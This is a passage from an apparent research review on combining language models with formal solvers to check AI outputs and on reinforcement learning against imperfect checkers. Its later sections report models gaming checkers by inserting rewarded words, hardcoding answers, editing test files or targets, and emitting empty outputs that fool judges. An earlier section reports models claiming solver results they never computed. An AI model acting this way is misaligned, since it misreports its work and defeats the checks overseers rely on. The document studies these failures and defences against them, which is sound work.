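Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over LLM judges. The figures in the table work out to a gain of nearly 18 percentage points over the plain judge. Letting the judge run Python adds 6.5 points, a little over a third of that gain.

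Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to formal proof. They argue that a Python script checks particular cases, whereas Dafny proves that a rule holds for all inputs. But by the time Dafny runs, every fact has a fixed value, so there is only one case to check, and a line of Python would give the same answer as Z3. The remaining gap more plausibly comes from asking the model narrow questions and combining its answers by fixed rules. A version that combined the same facts with ordinary code would settle this, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

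The narrow questions seem to help weaker models. On Deceivers, a judge with 7 billion parameters using FormalJudge was over 90% accurate on agents ten times its size. The ordinary judges' accuracy fell to between 62% and 71% on the largest agents.

The labels in Deceivers also favour FormalJudge. The researchers broke the agents' tools on purpose and expected a record to be deceptive if the agent gave a substantive answer without admitting the failure. That is almost exactly the rule FormalJudge applied to the media ethics memo, whereas the plain judge had to decide for itself what counts as deceptive. On the other two benchmarks, FormalJudge's average advantage is about 12 points.

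The study's main weakness is its ground truth. Zhou and colleagues say that three frontier models judged each record in three rounds and that they took the majority vote as the correct answer. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.5, the model they were testing as a judge. Their appendix says Opus 4.5 alone labelled the VitaBench records. The accuracy figures for these benchmarks therefore measure agreement with language models. If the models that set the labels overlook a wrong hotel date, a checker that catches it is marked wrong. The results therefore can't show that a solver finds violations the best judges miss, which would be the strongest reason to use a solver.

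### When an extracted fact is wrong

Suppose a verdict needs ten facts, and a language model extracts each one correctly 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. With 15 facts, the number that FormalJudge uses to detect deception, the chance falls to 74%. The solver cannot correct these errors, because it takes the facts as given. To get all ten facts right 95% of the time, the model would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each one.

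A wrong fact doesn't always change the verdict. If the model misread the price of the Paris flight as $430, the trip would still be within budget, but if it misread the arrival date as 15 March, the solver would miss the violation.

The form of the rule affects which errors are more common. Suppose an output must meet ten conditions, each of which depends on one fact:

- An output that meets all ten passes only if the model reads every fact correctly, so the checker wrongly rejects 18% of such outputs.
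- An output that breaks one condition passes only if the model misreads that fact and gets the other nine right. The chance of this is 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or about 1.7%.

Adding conditions to such a rule therefore mainly increases false rejections. If meeting any one condition is enough, adding conditions mainly increases false acceptances. For example, if a shop gives a refund for any of ten reasons, a customer with no valid reason would get a refund 18% of the time.

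The errors may not be independent, because a model that misunderstands a document may get several facts about it wrong at once. The mistakes are then concentrated in fewer cases, so all ten facts are right more than 82% of the time.

One remedy is to leave less to the language model. In the trip example, a parser can read all the dates and prices that the tools returned. Another remedy is to let the system abstain. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a system that checks a figure in a financial claim against the company's filings. A language model proposes which facts and formula to use, and the system checks the proposal against the filings before Z3 tests the figure. The system abstains if the filings don't support the facts it needs.

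Zhou and colleagues say that most of FormalJudge's remaining errors come from breaking down requests and extracting facts. They describe the system as immune to persuasion because the solver does not use the agent's explanations. But for 12 of the 15 questions about deception, the model that extracts the facts receives some of the agent's own output, so a persuasive agent could still mislead it.

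*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) examines systems in which a language model performs the last step, reporting the solver's verdict to the user. An error in this step can give the user a wrong answer even when the verdict is correct.

### Checking an argument step by step

An argument can also be split, because its steps are of different kinds. In *VeryTrace* (2026), a program recalculates each computation and compares the result with the one in the argument, while a language model checks only whether each deduction follows from its stated premises by the stated rule. VERGE (2026) sends formal claims to a solver and less formal ones to language-model judges. According to *LEANGUARD* (2026), VERGE also locates errors and uses them to guide revisions of the answer. *LogicTrack* (2026) formalises each step separately and goes back to the first one that fails, so that a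 mistake doesn't carry through the rest of the argument.

#### Adding formal evidence to proof grading

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) applies this approach to mathematical proofs in prose. It breaks a proof into small steps, and a language model picks out the suspicious ones, about a third of the total. A program checks these suspicious steps if they involve only numbers. For the others, a model translates the step into a Lean statement, and another model call scores whether the translation is faithful. If the score is high enough, the system tries to prove the statement or its negation, and treats a failed attempt as inconclusive. A language model then weighs the evidence and decides whether the proof is correct and, if not, where it first goes wrong.

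In one example, a proof concluded from the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 that a = 4/3. Lean proved this false. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. The paper's commentary incorrectly gives 4/5, an error Lean couldn't catch because it is in the prose.

FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 correctly classified 93.7% of 350 expert-labelled olympiad proofs as valid or invalid, compared with 88.3% when GPT-5.4 judged them directly. The error counts show where the improvement came from, and a second set of 200 university-level proofs shows the same pattern.

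| | GPT-5.4 directly | FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad: wrong proofs accepted | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 |
| Olympiad: correct proofs rejected | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 |
| University: wrong proofs accepted | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |
| University: correct proofs rejected | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |

FaithSieve's formal evidence did not reduce false acceptance of bad proofs, but it reduced false rejection of good ones by more than half, probably because a Lean proof can show that a judge's objection to a valid step is mistaken. FaithSieve also got better at finding the first error. On the olympiad proofs, the share with exactly the right verdict and location rose from 72% to 81%.

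With GPT-5.4, breaking the proofs into small steps without formal or numerical checks left accuracy at 88%, so the gain came from the checks. With the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the small steps alone raised accuracy from 76% to 86%, and the checks added another three points.

The faithfulness test is the weak part. Two experts reviewed 135 of the Lean statements and found 20 unfaithful, 13 of which had passed the test. The test still helped, since accuracy fell to 86.3%, below the accuracy of judging directly, when Wang and colleagues loosened or removed it.

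FaithSieve also used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as a direct judgment. On a separate set of 200 reasoning problems, it found the right verdict and location 61% of the time, compared with 51% for Qwen3.5-9B when about as many tokens were spent on 241 votes per problem instead. GPT-4o, an old model, wrote all the proofs in the two main sets, and newer models' mistakes may be harder to isolate.

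#### Structured steps without a formal checker

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, check answers in small steps without a formal checker. A language model rewrites an answer as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change between states needs a justification, which may be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate LLM judges then decide whether each justification accounts for the whole change.

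The format is meant to expose hidden assumptions. Suppose an argument goes from x² = 3x to x = 3. This step divides by x, which is valid only if x is not zero, so a judge who looks at this step alone should ask what justifies that assumption. The same gap is easier to miss in a page of prose.

Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 arguments and had GPT-5.5 look for them, both step by step and by reading the whole argument. The step-by-step judges caught 29 of 32 hidden assumptions, compared with 20 for the judge that read the whole argument. Both methods caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors.

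Theoria's advantage disappeared on ordinary answers. It attempted 185 expert-level questions and certified 105 answers, 96 of which matched the answer key. When two ordinary judges each picked the 105 answers they were most confident about, 97 and 98 were right. But the methods often made different mistakes. Of the 77 answers that both Theoria and an ordinary Claude Opus judge accepted, 74 (96%) were right.

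Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, repeated the test in November with smaller open models and got less favorable results. On graduate-level science questions, the system certified 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were right, compared with 56.3% of the model's first answers. Generating eight answers and keeping only those with enough agreement took about as much compute and was right 82.9% of the time at the same coverage. The sample is too small for this difference to show which method is better.

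The system often refused to certify an answer because the model hadn't produced a valid series of steps for the judges to read, rather than because a judge had found a fault. This happened in 52 of the 88 problems completed in one diagnostic run. When the system did certify an argument, outside LLM auditors accepted it only 61–68% of the time, although far more of the answers were right. Some of the rejected arguments may have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, but without human experts Gupta and colleagues couldn't rule out mistakes by the auditors.

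### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a hybrid checker for chatbots that answer questions about a company's rules, such as who qualifies for a mortgage or a staff benefit. According to *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document, and language models turn it into formal rules and a list of variables, such as an applicant's income. The customer reviews the rules, using a report that links each one to its source sentence, and tests them on sample questions.

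When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the conversation into statements about those variables. The service uses formal logic to check these statements against the rules. The service returns its findings without blocking anything, and the customer's software decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for clarification. *VERAFI* (2025) links the service to a research method that writes such rules in SMT-LIB.

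AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules, but according to the documentation, a result of "valid" covers only what the variables capture. For example, if a school's rules allow late homework with a doctor's note, the service might mark "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" as valid, since no variable records whether the note is genuine.

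The documentation also says that accuracy depends on how well the language model translates the conversation. According to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation*, each translation comes with a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the system can report that a translation is ambiguous. This is better than hiding the uncertainty, but the score is an estimate that the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover. A customer would need to compare translations with human readings to find out how often high-scoring ones are wrong.

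### Law as a hard test

Law looks well suited to a hybrid checker because courts apply written rules to facts. It is also difficult to check because legal language leaves much unstated.

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Chinese criminal law called L4M, also known as L4L. One language model reads the case as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer, and each lists the facts and the relevant articles of the law. A third translates these into formulas for the solver Z3. If the formulas contradict each other, Z3 identifies a small conflicting set for the models to revise. A final model writes the verdict and the sentence.

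In one case, a man with earlier drug convictions sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets for 1,000 yuan. The prosecution model focused on the repeat offence, and the defence model focused on the confession. The Z3 solver checked the sentencing rules from the most severe down, and the only one that fitted was for a small quantity without serious circumstances, which allows up to three years in prison. L4M's proposed sentence was two years, while the court had given one year and two months. The solver could find the permitted range, but choosing a sentence within it required judgment.

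L4M chose the relevant articles better than the models that Chen and colleagues compared it with. For articles on specific crimes, its F1 score was 0.75, against 0.70 for GPT-4o. For general articles, such as those on repeat offenders, it scored 0.35, against 0.24 for Claude 4 Sonnet, but about seven in ten of the general articles it listed were wrong. Its sentences were off by an average of 17.3 months, slightly worse than Claude's 16.0. When the researchers supplied the right articles, L4M's error fell to 12.1 months, the lowest of any system.

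Chen and colleagues credit the solver with much of the improvement, because without Z3 the score for general articles fell to 0.15 and the sentencing error rose to 25.3 months. But they report the same results for GPT-4o with a search tool for statutes, which also lacks the prosecutor and defence models, so the comparison may reflect the loss of the whole system, not just the solver.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results with real non-disclosure agreements. The task was to decide whether a clause implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Each model answered directly, then translated the clause and the statement into logic. Z3 and the model then each gave a verdict on the translation.

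| Model | Direct answer | Model's verdict on the translation | Z3's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

For four of the five models, using the solver was less accurate than asking the model directly. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 48%. Part of the problem was that between 6% and 29% of these four models' programs still didn't work after three attempts at repair. All of Claude's programs worked by then, and Claude was the only model for which the solver beat a direct answer. Newer models may therefore do better.

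The models also added assumptions that were not in the contracts. For example, one clause required each party to return materials on request, but the translation added rules about what the parties could keep and which duties would outlast the agreement. Z3 reasons correctly from these added rules, so its verdict can follow logically from the translation but may not hold for the actual contract.

The higher scores in the middle column are less trustworthy than they look. The researchers had told the models to reach these verdicts by running the solver, but the models often reported a verdict without running it. These cases ranged from 15% of the total for gpt-oss-120b to 53% for Qwen. A user would have seen what looked like the result of a formal check, but the model had only guessed that result.

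Even a perfect translation would leave open which assumptions a reader may make. One clause lets a company use confidential information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Many readers would say this implies that the company may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, but that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers relabelled an existing dataset by strict logic, they changed 89 examples from "implies" or "contradicts" to "neither", either because the original label depended on an unstated assumption like this one or because the texts were unrelated. Their two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and a logician settled the rest.

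Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict, and asking a lawyer whether to accept them. The lawyer would answer only a specific question, such as whether the agreement states a purpose, instead of checking the whole translation.

Some areas of law need fewer such decisions. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes certifying results such as deadlines, tax calculations and eligibility for benefits, where the rules usually leave little room for interpretation. For questions such as whether a penalty is proportionate, the proposed checker would confirm only that an argument covers every required step and that its deductions are valid, so people could still disagree about the premises. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but no proof can settle whether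 it covers a tank on a war memorial.

Catala, a programming language for legislation, shows how software can mark this boundary. Statutes often state a general rule and then list exceptions, and Catala programs have the same structure. A program uses the general rule unless an exception applies. If two exceptions apply at once, it reports a conflict, and a person has to decide what the law means. According to Heydari and Leowald, formalising the French rules on family benefits in Catala exposed an error in the software that calculates the payments.

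## What happens when a model is trained against the checker?

AI companies also use checkers to train language models, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checkers are usually answer keys, unit tests or proof assistants. The model attempts each problem several times, and the checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely, and the others less likely. DeepSeek popularised the method with its R1 model in 2025.

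When a checker grades finished work, a false acceptance makes one grade wrong. In training, it also makes the model slightly more likely to produce the same kind of wrong answer, which the checker may accept again. Over hundreds of rounds, these answers can go from being rare to being most of what the model writes.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a checker's errors are random. It passes each wrong answer with probability a, the false-acceptance rate, and fails each correct answer with probability b, the false-rejection rate. Let r be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns a on average, and a correct one earns 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

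expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r.

The first term, a, is the same for every attempt, so it disappears when the training program subtracts the average. This leaves the true signal multiplied by 1 − a − b. The table applies this to the two MATH-500 graders from the section on judges' accuracy, using rounded error rates and a problem that the model solves in a quarter of its attempts.

| | No errors | LLM judge | Rule-based checker |
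|---|---|---|---|
| False-acceptance rate, a | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| False-rejection rate, b | 0 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Signal, 1 − a − b | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average reward | 0.25 | 0.465 | 0.225 |
| Correct attempt, compared with the average | +0.75 | +0.375 | +0.675 |
| Wrong attempt, compared with the average | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.225 |

The judge gives the highest average reward but only half the useful signal. Many training programs also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the signal but not its sign.

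*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that when 1 − a − b is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change the final result, given enough training. At zero, the rewards carry no information. Below zero, wrong answers earn more than correct ones on average, and accuracy falls. The team found the same change at zero when they added random errors to the grading of Python programs.

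Real training runs stop before the slower model catches up, so the direction of the checker's errors also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments with a signal of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. With an accurate checker, it scored 20.8.

### Evidence that moderate noise does little harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. For each problem in each round, they reversed all the results together with probability p, which makes a and b both equal to p and the signal 1 − 2p. With p up to 20%, the model finished within 1 percentage point of one trained on clean results. At 30% it was about 2 points behind, and at 40%, where the signal is only 0.2, and above, it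 did much worse. Even at the low rates, the uncertainty allows for losses of up to about 4 points.

How the errors are distributed also matters. Reversing results for individual attempts, rather than for all attempts at a problem together, lowered performance by 3 to 5 points even at a 10% error rate, although most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

Some models tolerate much less noise than others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

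The formula can also be too pessimistic. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, for which the formula predicts no gain, and 29.1 points when trained with correct ones. Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete about 55% of the problems from memory, while a Llama model could complete about 4%. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 used a Qwen model, so some of the reassuring results may be due more to Qwen than to RLVR.

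### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In practice, many of a checker's errors depend on what a response contains, so a model can learn to include the content that causes them. It cannot do this when errors are random.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They changed an exact checker so that it also accepted any response containing one chosen word. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model solved 0.6% of the problems at the end of training, compared with 85.6% after training with the exact checker. It had learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637.

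The models began by solving about 20% of the problems, so an ordinary attempt earned an average reward of about 0.2. Any response containing the word earned 1, so training favoured the word over the arithmetic. As more responses contained it, the false-acceptance rate rose towards 1 and the useful signal fell towards 0. The team found that training could collapse even when false acceptances were very rare at the start, so an error rate measured before training would have given little warning.

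Rewarding a different word, a polite opening, did less damage. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because the model put the word in front of mostly correct working. Once every response passed, the rewards no longer distinguished good working from bad, and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mainly on how often the model already produces the rewarded pattern, and on whether responses with that pattern tend to be better or worse than average.

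They also tried a checker that accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and accuracy again levelled off. They then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on one side only. This checker wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start but produced worse models, apparently because the models learned to aim consistently too high or too low.

False rejections are usually less harmful, because a model gains nothing by triggering them. In an extreme test, the checker failed every correct answer written in English, so b, the share of correct answers rejected, began close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. But if a checker fails every answer in one subject, the model has no way around the rejections and learns nothing from that subject.

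### Training against LLM judges

*From Accuracy to Robustness* used small LLM judges to reconsider answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. An ordinary judge raised the trained model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems from 55.0 to 57.3. Fine-tuning this judge on labelled examples then made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. The share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%.

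The improved judge did worse in training. After about 450 steps the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's separate grades for a sample of the same responses showed no matching improvement. Accuracy later fell steeply. The model had learned to produce nearly empty or meaningless responses that the judge accepted.

The ordinary judge had similar weaknesses when *From Accuracy to Robustness* probed it with artificial responses. It may have gone unexploited in training only because the model wasn't capable enough to find them. A judge that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning was much harder to fool, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Mahmud's judges of hardware code, by contrast, were more accurate when they reasoned first. Written reasoning may help a judge find ordinary mistakes but also give a model trained against it more to exploit.

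Gupta and Joshi describe other collapses of this kind. In one study, 94% of the model's outputs were the same short stock phrase. In another, 5 of 10 runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. Retraining the judge on the tricks that had worked prevented the collapses and cut the average number of false acceptances per run from 655 to 42. But a new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

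A more capable judge also can't fix bad grading criteria. In a study of medical answers that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria the model hadn't met. A strong judge showed no such trend, but other judges who compared the answers without the list of criteria preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's on 78% of the prompts.

### Mechanical checkers have loopholes too

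A model can also learn to pass a mechanical checker without doing the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that describe several trains and state which go east. The model must find the rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests whether the model's rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle.

Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. The list passes because the checker tests only the directions. To detect this shortcut, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains, left their cars and colours unchanged, and ran the same answer again. A genuine rule still works, but a list of names fails. GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, which had been trained with RLVR, took the shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini took it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium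 and 84 at high.

These models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. The copy trained with the original checker increasingly passed without a working rule, which hardly ever happened when the renaming test was the reward. Like a specification that is too weak, the original checker accepted answers that should have failed, and training was efficient at finding them.

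#### Test files that the model can change

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic game of combining numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both its solution file and the test file, as can happen in real coding environments. Of eight models trained with RLVR alone, two learned to cheat. One of the two usually changed the target to a number it could reach.

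The team then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, and trained them again with RLVR. About 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, contained cheating, because the team had followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed the tests. Two of the six models went on to cheat in 80–90% of their attempts at the peak, and became worse at the actual game. Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on the same examples but hardly ever cheated.

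#### A leaky test suite

Ordinary weak tests did much less damage in Zhang's experiment with the MBPP Python problems. Training on the original tests gave a small model 8.37 percentage points more reward than training on the much larger extended set. But on problems outside the training set, the model trained on the extended tests scored 0.20 points higher, a difference well within the margin of error, so the extra reward reflected no extra ability.

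False acceptances didn't become more common during training, even when Zhang trained two other models for twice as long. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and the weak tests kept accepting them. Each weak set of tests accepted different mistakes, so probably no single trick worked across many problems. All three models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might find such a trick.

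Proof assistants also need care. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) found that a trained prover's Lean proofs sometimes compiled and passed a search for the word `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, but still depended on the axiom behind `sorry`.

### How both findings can be true

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors every time the model was given a problem. A wrong answer that passed in one round was no more likely to pass in the next, so the accidental rewards cancelled out over many rounds. Egashira and colleagues' checker rewarded the same word every time, and their model could produce that word in any answer. The two results therefore concern different properties of a checker, its error rate and whether the model can trigger its errors.

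Plesner and colleagues state that their random errors don't represent persistent blind spots. When they replaced the unit tests with LLM judges, the model's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These were single runs, but they suggest that whether an imperfect checker is good enough depends on which one a company uses.

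Some errors persist but give the model no general trick to learn, as in Zhang's experiment. Gupta and Joshi cite another case, in which researchers replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong ones. Accuracy fell gradually as the share of wrong answers grew, by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

### Finding the loopholes before training

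A developer can fuzz a checker before training by feeding it many bad responses and looking for any that pass. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran lenient and strict versions of three checkers on the same responses. A response that the lenient version accepts and the strict one rejects reveals either a loophole in the lenient version or an excessive rule in the strict one. Adding the strict rules one at a time shows which ones matter. The table gives the share of wrong responses that passed.

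| Checker | Lenient version | After the most useful fixes | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical answers | 83% | 23%, after requiring a clearly marked final answer | 0% |
| Requests to software tools | 87% | 37%, after checking the tool's name and the values in the request | 0% |
| Code | 55% | 26%, after ignoring printed text; 0%, after adding hidden tests | 0% |

Ray deliberately wrote the bugs into the lenient checkers, and the zeros for the strict versions apply only to the responses in the experiment. But the loopholes were easy to find. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search got a wrong answer past the lenient mathematics checker within two attempts.

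Ray also tested existing software. The widely used program math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers by Ray's standard. All 10 mentioned the right value but didn't present it as the final answer. A stricter program accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third program, for tool requests, couldn't read any of the 80 wrong responses it was given, so its false-acceptance rate of zero is misleading on its own.

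Language models can do part of this work. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a cycle with three agents. One tries to pass without doing the task, another repairs the checker, and a third confirms that a legitimate solution still passes. Without that last step, the repairs could gradually replace false acceptances with false rejections. The cycle ends when the first agent finds no more loopholes or the budget runs out, so some may remain.

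Zhang's simpler audit for weak tests samples 16 programs per problem from the model before training and counts how many pass the original tests but fail the extended ones. This count predicted well which problems would later reward wrong programs. Repairing the worst 18 of the 250 test sets would have removed about half of the false acceptances.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

The attacker in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) can read the checker's code but can't edit it. The same separation should apply in training. The grader needs its own copy of both the tests and the problem, since one of Khalifa and colleagues' models cheated by changing the target instead of the tests. Lean's Comparator likewise keeps a trusted copy of the theorem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which protecting the graders of tool-using agents cut the exploit rate from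 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' task success.

Isolation stops a model from tampering with the checker, but it wouldn't have helped with the train puzzles, where the models never touched the checker and the rule had to change.

When an accurate checker is impractical to use at every training step, occasional use can still help. Egashira and colleagues switched to the exact checker once every 10 steps, and this kept accuracy from levelling off. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step, and even then the model kept using the rewarded word, now alongside correct arithmetic.

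A proof assistant can provide such a check when there is no answer key. Training a model on its own most common answer tends to collapse in long runs because that answer can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that a system that rewarded the most common answer only after proving it in Lean did about as well as training with the real key. For one model, the average scores were 35.40 with the Lean check and 35.56 with the key. The result still depended on how faithfully a language model translated the answers into Lean, and only about 85% of the answers the system accepted were correct.

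### Reporting the direction of errors

Two checkers with the same signal can pose very different risks. The signal, 1 − a − b, is 0.9 for a checker that fails 10% of correct answers and passes no wrong ones, and also for one that fails no correct answers and passes 10% of wrong ones. The first will probably slow training a little. The second may do no worse, or it may contain a loophole that the model exploits for the rest of the run.

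Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting the two rates separately. They also recommend tracking a more trustworthy measure of accuracy alongside the training reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the reward alone made step 450 look like a major improvement, and only GPT-4o's separate grades showed that the judge had failed.
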